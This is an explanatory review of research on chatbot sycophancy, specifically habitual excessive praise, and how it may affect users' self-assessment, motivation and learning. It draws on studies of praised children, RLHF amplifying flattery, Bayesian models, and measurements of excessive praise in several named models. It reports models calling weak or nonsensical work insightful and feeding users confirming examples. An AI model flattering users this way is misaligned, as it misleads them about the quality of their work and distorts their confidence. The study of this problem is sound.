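# Long-term effects of habitual machine praise on users' self-assessment and learning

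## Machine praise, self-assessment and the claims at issue

Machine praise is a computer system's positive evaluation of a user's traits, efforts or work. Chatbots give it often, and not only for good work. Suppose a student shows a chatbot three mediocre essays over a term, and the chatbot calls each one insightful. Months or years of such replies might change how accurately the student judges an essay, how hard they work on the next one, and how they react to a C from a teacher.

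No known trial has followed praised users for years. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed chatbot users for three weeks. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week trial, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). Any claim about effects over years is therefore an extrapolation from trials like these or from older research on praised children, leniently graded students and adults who overrate themselves.

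### Praise, agreement and validation

Researchers usually discuss machine praise under the heading of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. These behaviours can occur separately. A chatbot agrees when it accepts a student's claim that the First World War began in 1915. It validates when it tells someone that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right, without necessarily rating their ability or work. An example is "I understand why you feel that way", in reply to a complaint about a harsh teacher. "That is a brilliant insight" is praise because it rates the user's thinking. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*, the source of both quoted examples, that a model can disagree with users while praising them too much, or agree without praising them.

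Much of the research on chatbots concerns agreement or validation rather than praise. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, designed their sycophantic chatbot to support users' views and reasoning, so their findings apply to praise for essays only by analogy.

Researchers define praise slightly differently. Henderlong and Lepper, in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), exclude neutral feedback ("You scored 90%") and encouragement ("You can do it!"). They also exclude "That's right", whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues count "That's correct" as praise of the weakest intensity. This difference alone could lead two studies to report different amounts of praise in the same conversation.

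Psychologists classify praise by what the speaker is rating. Person praise rates a trait, as in "You're brilliant." It is also called ability praise when the trait is an ability. Process praise rates effort, strategy or persistence, as in "You thought through this carefully." Outcome praise rates the product, as in "That's a strong argument." Corpus and Lepper (2007) use the term product praise for outcome praise such as "What a wonderful oil painting."

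The child studies define inflated praise by its wording alone, so a gifted child can receive inflated praise and deserve it. In *The Praise Paradox*, Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) contrast "You made a beautiful drawing!" with the inflated "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!" Excessive praise, by contrast, goes beyond what the work merits. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that this depends on the person as well as the work, since congratulating a small child for adding 5 and 5 is fine but congratulating a mathematics professor for it is flattery. By these definitions, calling a mediocre essay "insightful" is outcome praise that is probably excessive but hardly inflated.

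### Why training can favour flattery

Chatbots flatter partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score, and training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed how a slight bias among raters can grow during this process. As an illustration, suppose that raters choosing between a flattering answer and a plain one of equal quality pick the flattering one 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, odds of 60 to 40 become a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly training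 favours high-scoring answers. At β = 2, a chatbot that flattered in half its answers before training would flatter in 69% of them afterwards; at β = 5, in 88%. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with false beliefs, but the formula holds for any feature of an answer, including praise.

The size of the raters' bias is less clear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three datasets of human choices by how much each validated the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply, they preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the split is about 59 to 41, close to the example above. But in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries, raters showed almost no preference (15.8% against 14.3%). The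 preference for validation was often strongest where validation was appropriate, for instance where users had their facts right.

So human ratings probably explain only some of the flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personalisation also contributes. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Customers' preferences may matter too. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) clearly preferred the validating chatbot, which gives developers a reason to keep it validating.

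### Calibration, effort and resilience

Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their own performance match their measured performance. If the student expects 80% on an essay and scores 60%, they have overestimated by 20 points. Researchers often average such gaps over a group. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, for example, uses a bias index, mean confidence minus mean accuracy, in which a positive number means overconfidence. The average can mislead because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If a classmate expects 50% and scores 70%, the pair's bias is zero although each was off by 20 points. Praise need not damage calibration. If flattery raises both students' expectations by 10 points and their scores don't change, the first student's error grows to 30 points, but the classmate's shrinks to 10.

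*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimating one's score (overestimation) from overrating one's rank (overplacement) and being too certain (overprecision). A student who believes their essay is the best in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced it. A student who is 90% sure their mark will fall between 78 and 82, but is right about such ranges only half the time, is overprecise. The better-than-average effect, which concerns rank, is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits. Self-enhancement, the broadest term, means seeing oneself more favourably than some standard, such as test scores or others' ratings, justifies.

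Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by saying that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay near what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 on a quiz and got 2 might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for everyone else. They would overestimate their own score by a point and still believe they were below average, even if everyone else also got 2. A student can likewise overestimate their work on a difficult essay without any flattery, so a study needs an unpraised comparison group before it can attribute the error to a chatbot's praise.

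Effort covers how long people work at something and whether they choose hard tasks or safe ones. Resilience after failure includes whether they try again and how they feel about themselves. Henderlong and Lepper urged researchers to measure behaviour after failure, because praise can encourage habits that look healthy while a child is succeeding but turn out badly at the first setback. An experiment that ends with the praise would miss the later harm.

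Many of these studies draw on the idea of a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their ability rather than having a fixed amount. Brummelman and colleagues argue that person praise pushes children towards the fixed view, so that they take failure as proof that they lack the praised quality. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) noted that most of the work on person and process praise has tested children. Whether adult chatbot users react the same way is an open question.

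### Four rival predictions

People disagree about what repeated praise does. The main positions developed in research on parents and teachers, well before there were concerns about chatbots.

Praise may inflate self-views. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) calls this the self-inflation hypothesis, in which children internalise inflated praise and form narcissistic views of themselves. Narcissism here means an everyday personality trait of feeling superior, entitled and in need of admiration, not a clinical diagnosis. Self-esteem, by contrast, is a person's sense of their own worth, without any claim to be superior. Some chatbot users fear this kind of inflation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on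 Reddit, and found people warning that such praise would give students "main-character-syndrome". If these users are right, the student with the three essays will soon expect 90% while still scoring 60%.

In the 2017 study, Brummelman and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with a self-deflation hypothesis, in which inflated praise sets standards that children cannot meet and their self-esteem eventually falls. A child who hears that they did incredibly well infers that they should do incredibly well all the time, fears falling short, and avoids harder tasks. They expect this chiefly in children whose self-esteem is already low. In June 2026, Brummelman added in *The delicate art of raising children's self-esteem* that newer research had strengthened the case against relying on praise to raise self-esteem. A student who reacted this way would pick safer essay topics and be very upset by the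 C.

People may also simply not believe the praise. Henderlong and Lepper treat perceived sincerity as a condition that praise has to meet before anything else about it matters, and they suspect that effusive or very general praise often fails to meet it. *How Praise Can Motivate—or Stifle*, a column from the American Federation of Teachers, reports that most researchers take it as self-evident that students dismiss praise they find untruthful. Both sources concede that there was little research on perceived sincerity, so this view has little evidence behind it. Praise may also influence people who recognise it as insincere, as it did in experiments on computer praise cited by Vennemeyer and colleagues. If students do discount the praise, its only effect is that they learn to skip the first line of every reply.

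Finally, people may come to depend on the praise. Henderlong and Lepper describe how praise can make people's sense of worth depend on doing well (contingent self-worth), which leaves them helpless when they run into difficulty. Users in Noshin and colleagues' collection described needing ChatGPT's validation, and some compared it to addiction. The researchers estimated that such worries made up about 1.4% of the discussion, and that about 0.26% of users voiced concern about inflated self-views. These estimates are based on word lists and reflect which fears people voice, not how often the harm occurs. Dependence might not affect calibration, since the student could judge the essay quite accurately and still be unable to hand it in without asking the chatbot first.

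More than one of these claims could be true, for different people or for the same person at different times. Group averages might then show very little effect.

### Long-term claims before long-term data

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined several of these predictions in a single model. They argued that sycophantic replies raise users' confidence in their abilities and make them feel valued in the short term. With long exposure, they expected overconfidence, weaker critical thinking, emotional dependency and reduced resilience. They also made two fairly testable proposals: flattery that draws on personal details should do more harm than generic flattery, and the harm should shrink when the chatbot also prompts users to reflect, for example by asking what makes them so confident.

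This was a conceptual paper with no new data, and Du and colleagues themselves called for longitudinal studies. Yet they often presented predictions as findings, such as the statement that long-term exposure "carries significant cognitive risks". At the time, no trial had followed flattered users for the months or years needed to support that statement. The model is also hard to refute because it predicts both that users will come to rely on the chatbot too much and that they may tire of it and leave. Du and colleagues suggest that people who take replies at face value will trust them, while people who check will grow suspicious. But they add that users switch between these modes, so almost any result could fit the model. The predictions may be right, but they are hypotheses and need experiments that could count against them.

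The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people assigned a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people assigned a neutral one. The researchers report d = 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.95. This is a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group would score above the sycophantic group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. Sycophancy itself is much easier to detect than its effects after three weeks. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports d = 2.32 between participants' ratings of how sycophantic two kinds of chatbot seemed.

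In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses before they collect data. This stops them from measuring twenty things and presenting the one that worked as their prediction. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered all their studies and listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so their result on it deserves less confidence than a confirmed main prediction.

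A direct replication repeats a study with new participants and keeps the methods as close to the original as possible. For the satisfaction result, it would use the same chatbots and questions and run for another three weeks. A study that replaced personal dilemmas with student essays would test something broader. If it found no effect, nobody could tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new setting explained the difference.

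## How praise could change what people believe about themselves

People can treat praise as a social message, inferring from it what the speaker thinks and expects of them, or as evidence of how good their work is. Psychologists have mostly studied praise as a social message, and some recent research on chatbots is about praise as evidence. Very little of this research involves a source that can keep giving praise indefinitely, so applying it to chatbots takes some guesswork.

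### Five conditions for helpful praise

Henderlong and Lepper reviewed research published from 1970 to 2001 on praise and intrinsic motivation, which is the wish to do something for its own sake. Praise increased children's motivation in some studies, reduced it in others, and made no difference in still others. To reconcile these results, they proposed that praise helps most when it seems sincere, credits success to causes the child controls, leaves the child feeling that they acted by choice, conveys competence without relying on comparisons with others, and sets standards the child can meet.

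A chatbot lacks some of the usual clues to insincerity. People grow suspicious when a speaker's expression contradicts the words or when the speaker pauses to search for something nice to say, but a chatbot has no face and seldom hesitates. However, Henderlong and Lepper also expected children to dismiss praise for hard work from someone who had no way of seeing the work, and a chatbot that receives a finished essay has no way to detect how long it took. They advised using praise somewhat sparingly so that it doesn't become empty, and a chatbot that praises every essay doesn't do this.

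Students may still be slow to suspect the praise, since even adults have trouble detecting insincere flattery aimed at themselves. People may also accept praise only when it fits what they already believe. If so, flattery would mostly influence students who already overrate their essays. Students who underrate theirs would dismiss it, though believing it might make their self-assessment more accurate.

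Praise can also suggest why a student succeeded. Person praise credits something the student can't easily change, while process praise credits something they can do again. Researchers have run experiments with children to test whether person praise makes later failure harder to take. Corpus and Good added in a later review, *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, that small differences in wording matter. "You are good at math" describes a lasting trait, whereas "You did a good job in math" describes one occasion. They also warned that adolescents may hear praise for effort as a consolation prize.

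When a chatbot calls an essay insightful without explaining why the student did well, the student has to infer the reason. One insightful essay could be due to luck or an easy topic, but twenty in a row look more like talent, even if the chatbot never mentions talent. Repeated praise for outcomes might therefore work like praise for ability, though this is a guess.

In many of the studies that found benefits, the praise included real information about competence. In one study that Henderlong and Lepper describe, students told they had found more hidden figures than the average high-school student were more motivated afterwards than students who got no praise. But people who learn to judge themselves by comparison may cope badly when someone beats them. Corpus and Good report that later work found that such comparisons harmed children's motivation in the long term.

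A researcher who tests children one at a time can tell each of them that they are top of the class, but a teacher can't. This is one reason Henderlong and Lepper doubted that laboratory results would carry over to classrooms. Like the researcher, a chatbot can privately tell each of thirty classmates that their essay stands out, which gives every one of them some reason to overrate their rank.

Useful praise sets standards by showing people what good work looks like. In a study by Scheer, children who heard "Great! I like the way you are sorting by shape" later performed better than children who heard only "Great!" or no praise. Henderlong and Lepper worried that praise could set standards too high, and researchers have since tested this with inflated praise. Indiscriminate praise could also set standards too low. A student whose mediocre essays are all called "insightful" may judge their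 own work consistently but have the wrong idea of what an insightful essay is. They would then overrate their classmates' essays too, so researchers could ask students to grade someone else's work to help distinguish this problem from an inflated self-view.

### Informative and controlling praise

The condition about acting by choice comes largely from the psychologists Deci and Ryan. In their account, which Henderlong and Lepper summarise, praise has an informative aspect, which strengthens people's sense that they are competent and acting for their own reasons, and a controlling aspect, which makes them feel that they are acting to satisfy someone else. Whether praise raises or lowers intrinsic motivation depends on which aspect stands out.

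Pittman and colleagues tested this in 1980 with adults solving puzzles. They told some participants that they were doing really well compared with most others. They told a second group that they were doing really well and that the experimenter could use their data if they kept it up. The first group later spent more free time on the puzzles than people who had received no feedback, but the second group, whose praise was controlling, did not. Other experimenters did find that controlling praise reduced children's interest. Henderlong and Lepper concede that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a sentence of praise is controlling, which tempts researchers to call it controlling because it had a bad effect.

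A chatbot's praise probably seems informative at first, since the chatbot gains nothing obvious from another essay, but repetition could change that. Expected prizes can undermine motivation. Henderlong and Lepper think praise usually avoids this problem because it is unexpected, but they describe an exception. Over four weeks, Birch and colleagues praised some preschoolers for drinking kefir, a yogurt-like drink, and gave others snacks and cinema tickets for it. Both groups ended up liking kefir less than before, while children who got the same gifts whether or not they drank it liked it more. Henderlong and Lepper say the praise backfired partly because the children had come to expect it.

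Researchers have described expected praise as rare, but chatbots could make it routine. The kefir result concerns preschoolers and a drink, not adults and essays, but if it carries over, students might come to enjoy writing less without changing their minds about how well they write. Someone who gets constant praise may also take its absence as a sign of failure. A teacher who returns an essay with corrections and no compliments would then seem harsher than they meant to be.

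### When praise implies low ability

Praise can also lower people's opinion of themselves. In a 1986 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, two adults took a test of ability and then worked on a related task. Two "teachers", secretly working with the experimenters, told both adults that their solutions were correct but praised only one of them. The praised adults typically concluded that they had done badly on the earlier test, and they felt worse. They probably reasoned that the teachers had seen their scores and would praise a correct answer only if it surprised them.

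*The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) recounts a debate among psychologists about why praise can make someone seem less able. In the best-supported explanation, people assume that teachers praise effort, and that anyone who needed a lot of effort to succeed must have less ability. Hofer proposed a simpler explanation, that people take praise as a sign that the teacher was surprised. Hofer supported this by finding the effect even after telling participants that both students had tried equally hard.

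On average, 64% of participants in such studies drew the low-ability inference, though the figure varied a lot between studies. There is also some evidence from longer periods. Tacke and Linder found that, over twelve lessons, students whose teachers did not praise their answers on memory tasks came to rate their own memories more highly, unlike students who were praised for the same answers. Their ratings of other abilities, such as creativity, did not change.

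People make the inference only when the praiser knows their ability and judges people against one another, and children under about nine don't make it. Henderlong and Lepper doubted that the inference matters much in ordinary life, because two students rarely perform identically and then get different reactions from the same teacher in front of each other. They also associated it with praise for very easy tasks, whereas Kaspar and Stelz cite work that found it more often with difficult ones.

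A chatbot that praises everyone should seldom trigger this reaction. It usually doesn't have the user's test scores, and a student who knows that it calls every question great has no reason to feel singled out. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier work might be an exception. If it had read a student's last ten essays and then praised a correctly placed comma, the student could reasonably wonder whether the rest of the writing was poor.

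### Praise as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives what people should conclude from praise, which may differ from what they do conclude. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that they write well. Suppose also, for simplicity, that good writers always produce good essays and bad writers always produce bad ones. A discriminating reader praises 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones, so praise is three times as likely if the student writes well, and each praised essay triples the odds that they do. Three praised essays take the odds from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 96%.

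Suppose the praise comes from a chatbot that praises 90% of good essays and 80% of bad ones. Each compliment multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Three compliments therefore justify about 59% confidence, but a student who treats the chatbot like the discriminating reader will be 96% sure. These rates are invented and don't show how closely real chatbots' praise follows quality.

The gap can grow with time. Imagine a bad writer who submits ten essays and gets praise for eight. The chatbot withholds praise from 20% of bad essays and 10% of good ones, so each omission halves the odds that the student writes well. A student who knows this will pay attention to the two omissions, and their belief that they write well should fall to 39%. If the student mistakes the chatbot for the discriminating reader, the eight compliments outweigh the two omissions and that belief rises above 99%.

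If the chatbot praised everything, nobody could learn anything from its praise, and a careful student would stay at 50%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot judges each essay independently. If it overrates long sentences and the student always writes them, it will make the same mistake every time, and three compliments will give little more evidence than one.

### Confirming evidence and false confidence

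*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a related error can mislead even a perfectly rational person. In its model, a reasoner sees some initial data, d₀, and considers several hypotheses with different probabilities. The reasoner picks one hypothesis, h\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot what it is. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and supplies examples from the real world. As these accumulate, the reasoner's beliefs converge on the truth, or on the available hypothesis that fits it best.

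A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies examples that would be expected if h\* were true. The reasoner doesn't know this and updates as usual, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the new example. Batista and Griffiths averaged over all the hypotheses the reasoner might have picked and all the examples the chatbot might have sent. They found that the average probability of each hypothesis doesn't change, because the mixture of examples from such a chatbot is the same mixture that the reasoner's own beliefs predicted.

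Individuals do become more certain, however. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Eighty guess "even numbers going up by two" and twenty guess "any even numbers". A chatbot then sends each person examples that fit their guess. After many rounds, the split is still about eighty to twenty, but nearly everyone is now sure of their rule. This happens even to people who are not vain or stubborn, if they assume that the examples were not chosen to fit their guess.

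Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a variant of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. They saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot behaved.

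| Condition | What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sequence | Showed even-number sequences from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Chose valid sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Enthusiastically validated the participant's thinking, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% |
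| Rule confirming | Chose valid sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT | Ran the game with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

In an exploratory comparison, people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot (p < .001). Batista and Griffiths's preregistered predictions had weaker support. Confirming sequences led to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14). The default chatbot also led to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but this difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone (p = .043).

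The results for confidence are much clearer. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups was large (d = 1.04). Among people who never found the rule, confidence also rose with confirming sequences, by 10.5 points, and fell with disconfirming ones, by 15.8.

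The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. Most of the 62-point gap between it and the random sequences comes from people losing confidence after seeing the random ones. About 70% of those people still had the wrong rule at the end, so their doubts were mostly justified. The default chatbot seems to have done harm mainly by not raising these doubts. Uneven dropout complicates the comparison, since 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. But even if all the missing people's confidence had stayed the same, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

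The experiment tests the effect of confirming evidence, not of praise alone. The agreeable condition comes closest to praise, because the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent and correct. But they also let it choose the example sequences, so nobody can separate the effect of its compliments from that of its examples. Users of the agreeable chatbot also found the rule somewhat more often than users of the default one. Batista and Griffiths note that the task was abstract and had low stakes, and the median participant finished in about five minutes.

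The nearest equivalent for the student's essays is a chatbot that lists an essay's strengths and leaves out its faults. Even if every strength on the list is real, the student will come away too confident if they assume the list is a fair sample of what a careful reader would notice.

### Learning to discount praise

People can learn whose praise to trust, even as young children. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed 86 adults videos of two teachers, each looking at three good and three bad tracings of shapes. One teacher praised only the good ones and the other praised all six. The adults then had to choose between two hidden tracings by another student for a contest, one praised by each teacher. About 87% chose the one the selective teacher had praised. Of 40 children aged four and five who chose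 between two of their own hidden tracings, 72.5% did the same.

To test whether the children had simply trusted whichever teacher praised less, Asaba and colleagues ran a third experiment with 23 four-year-olds. Both teachers praised three of six tracings, but one praised the good ones and the other praised the bad ones. About 74% of the children trusted the teacher who had praised the good ones.

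These participants had a lot of help in judging the teachers' praise. They could see the tracings in the videos and tell good from bad, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't. They could also compare two teachers directly. Asaba and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know how good a tracing is can't tell whether a teacher's praise is appropriate. A student alone with a chatbot is often in that position, because they asked the chatbot to find out how good their essay was.

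In the earlier example, suppose the student thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is a discriminating reader (praising 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones) or a lenient one (90% and 80%). After three compliments in a row, they should be 73% sure that they write well and 62% sure that the chatbot is lenient. After ten in a row, they should be 87% sure that they write well but only 57% sure that the chatbot is lenient, because a discriminating reader would also praise most of a good writer's essays. But if, after the third essay, a teacher whom the student trusts completely tells them that they don't write well yet, they should be 95% sure that the chatbot is lenient.

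*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who reasons this way, judging both a claim and how sycophantic the chatbot is. The simulated user could quickly detect a very sycophantic chatbot, because its replies followed whatever the user had just said. Frequent errors unrelated to the user's messages were particularly hard to detect, because the user rarely had access to the truth. Blanket praise may be more like these errors, since it stays the same whatever the user writes. A user could check for it by submitting an essay they know is bad, but only someone already suspicious would think to do so.

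Real users may also misread the clues they do get. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and largely failed to notice the sycophancy. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another participant, who had a mistaken theory about the task, rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted them. A student who is already sure of their essays could likewise lose trust in a strict teacher rather than in the chatbot.

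## How much chatbots praise, and for what

The praise rates in the earlier examples were invented, but predicting the effects of years of machine praise requires real ones. The most detailed figures come from SyPr, a measure of excessive praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues developed in 2026. Other evidence comes from graded student answers, company data and users' own reports.

### How SyPr measures excess

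SyPr first uses a language model to label any praise in each sentence of a reply as person, process or outcome praise, and to rate its intensity from 0 to 1. The observed praise P for each type is the sum of these intensities, so two fairly warm compliments of the same type can score higher than a single effusive one.

The next step estimates how much praise the situation warrants. V is the quality of the user's contribution, from 0 to 1. On a maths problem a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, while a moral argument gets its score on a marking rubric. E is the score to expect from that kind of user, such as a five-year-old or an engineer. The warranted praise W for each type is then:

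W = 3.22 × S(−1.34 + 4.23 × (V − E))

Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Warranted praise therefore grows as users beat expectations but can never exceed 3.22. The last step finds the excess for each type and combines the three:

Excess = max(0, P − W)

SyPr score = weighted sum of the three excesses

Suppose a student's essay has a quality of 0.5, and the chatbot replies with two sentences of outcome praise with intensities of 0.8 and 0.6, for a total observed praise of 1.4. If the student usually writes at this level, V − E is zero, the warranted praise is 0.67 and the excess is 0.73. If a beginner with an expected score of 0.2 wrote the same essay, the warranted praise would be about 1.55, so the reply would not be excessive. If a professional with an expected score of 0.9 wrote it, the warranted praise would be only 0.15, and nearly all of the praise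 would be excessive.

Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as excessive or acceptable, and the team used some of these labels to set the numbers in the formula. On the remaining labels, the formula scored a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen acceptable one about 92% of the time. The figure was 70% when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies instead. A measure of validation alone did no better than guessing, so researchers can't use validation as a stand-in for praise.

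The standard for "excessive" is still the researchers' own. To check it, they asked two experienced American schoolteachers to label replies too, giving them a definition of praise but no other training. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 between the researchers, 0.58 between the teachers, and 0.45 on average between a teacher and the researchers. SyPr predicted the teachers' labels reasonably well (84% on the same test as before), but different judges would have produced somewhat different rates.

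### Excessive praise in four models

Vennemeyer and colleagues applied SyPr to four models, using 13,200 scripted messages. In each, a fictional user offers a piece of moral reasoning, an empty statement they consider profound, or an answer to a maths, chemistry or economics problem.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive praise in moral reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
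| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B (open-weight) | 81.8% | 29.0% | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.2% | 32.3% | 67.7% |

The rate of excessive praise depends more on the subject than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of chemistry replies and 1.3% of economics replies, compared with 41.9% in moral reasoning. The overall rates therefore depend on how many moral arguments and profound statements the researchers included, and they are not estimates for everyday use. An essay is more like a moral argument than a chemistry question because it has no answer key, so the student with the three essays probably gets excessive praise at a rate closer to the higher ones. This is a guess, because none of the messages contained a school essay.

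When the researchers judged replies by hand, they found excessive praise in 18.6% of Sonnet 4.6's and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, so the table is not good evidence that Sonnet flatters less. They also judged 17% of Sonnet's maths replies excessive, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.4's, so excessive praise isn't always rare in maths. In one example, Sonnet congratulated an engineer on simple arithmetic. GPT-5.4's results also contain a discrepancy. Half of the messages ended with "What do you think?", but its rates with and without the question (15.2% and 7.1%) average about 11%, not the reported 15.1%. The open-weight models' much higher rates come from the formula alone, because the researchers hand-labelled only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet replies.

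Asking for an opinion, as a student who submits an essay nearly always does, made excessive praise more common in all four models. The rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Sonnet.

Most of the praise, excessive or not, was outcome praise. The models seldom called users brilliant or hard-working. They much more often described an ordinary contribution as nuanced, original or deep, which Vennemeyer and colleagues call praise for insight. This was the most common kind of praise in every model and the kind that was most often excessive. For example, Sonnet described the nonsense sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having "a poetic, contemplative quality". Praise for simply completing a task was usually proportionate. The best-known experiments on children are harder to apply here because they compare person praise with process praise.

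The models also adjusted their praise too little. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the three types of praise together and sorted the replies into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted. Average warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest (0.04 to 8.12), but GPT-5.4's observed praise rose only about fourfold (0.43 to 1.87). The other models showed a similar pattern.

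The 200-fold figure probably exaggerates the problem. A total of 8.12 would take at least nine sentences of the most intense praise possible, which hardly anyone would want to read. The formula can produce such values because the researchers fitted it only to judgements about whether praise was excessive. Too little praise never counted as an error, so little kept the highest values realistic. The results are more informative for situations that warranted almost no praise, where GPT-5.4 still gave the equivalent of one lukewarm compliment per reply.

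SyPr covers short exchanges with invented users, so it can't show whether a chatbot praises someone more or less after a year of conversations. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure how the praise affects people.

### Praise for real students' answers

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, studied feedback on 3,041 answers to open-ended computer science questions that 79 students at a Spanish university had written for real assessments. Teachers marked and commented on every answer, and so did three low-cost models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and Google.

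The models praised something in 78–87% of their comments, compared with 64% for the teachers. The difference was greater for the worst answers, which teachers had scored 0 to 2 out of 10. Teachers praised 23% of these, while the models praised 47–57%. Teachers also pointed out a misunderstanding in 31.5% of the worst answers, compared with 5–7% for the models.

In the earlier example, the discriminating reader was three times as likely to praise a good essay as a bad one, while the flattering chatbot was only 1.125 times as likely. In Zhao and colleagues' study, teachers praised answers overall about 2.8 times as often as they praised the worst ones. For the models, the ratio was somewhere between 1.4 and 1.9. Machine praise in this setting was therefore some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence than a teacher's praise.

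The models' marks were a much better guide to the quality of an answer than their praise was. The marks correlated at about 0.8 with the teachers' marks. DeepSeek's model was on average half a point stricter than the teachers, yet it included praise in 84% of its comments. A student who sees 2 out of 10 beside a friendly comment can tell that the answer was bad, but someone who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for thoughts may never see a mark.

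Zhao and colleagues counted praise by searching for phrases such as "you cover" and "correctly", so some of what they counted may be fair acknowledgement of the one thing a weak answer got right. They also report that the models' tone hardly changed with the quality of the answer. This seems slightly overstated, because on a scale from −1 to +1, the tone of the models' comments averaged 0.17 to 0.26 for the worst answers and 0.37 to 0.40 overall. Teachers varied their tone much more, from −0.07 for the worst answers to +0.45 for the best.

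Some models praise student work less freely. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models with a teacher across three writing courses. The teacher made 209 praising comments to stronger students and 91 to weaker ones. The researchers recorded no praise for the stronger students from at least one model when it had no example feedback to imitate. Instructions and choice of model can evidently make a large difference, so students who use chatbot feedback do not all receive the same amount of praise.

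### Everyday conversations and newer models

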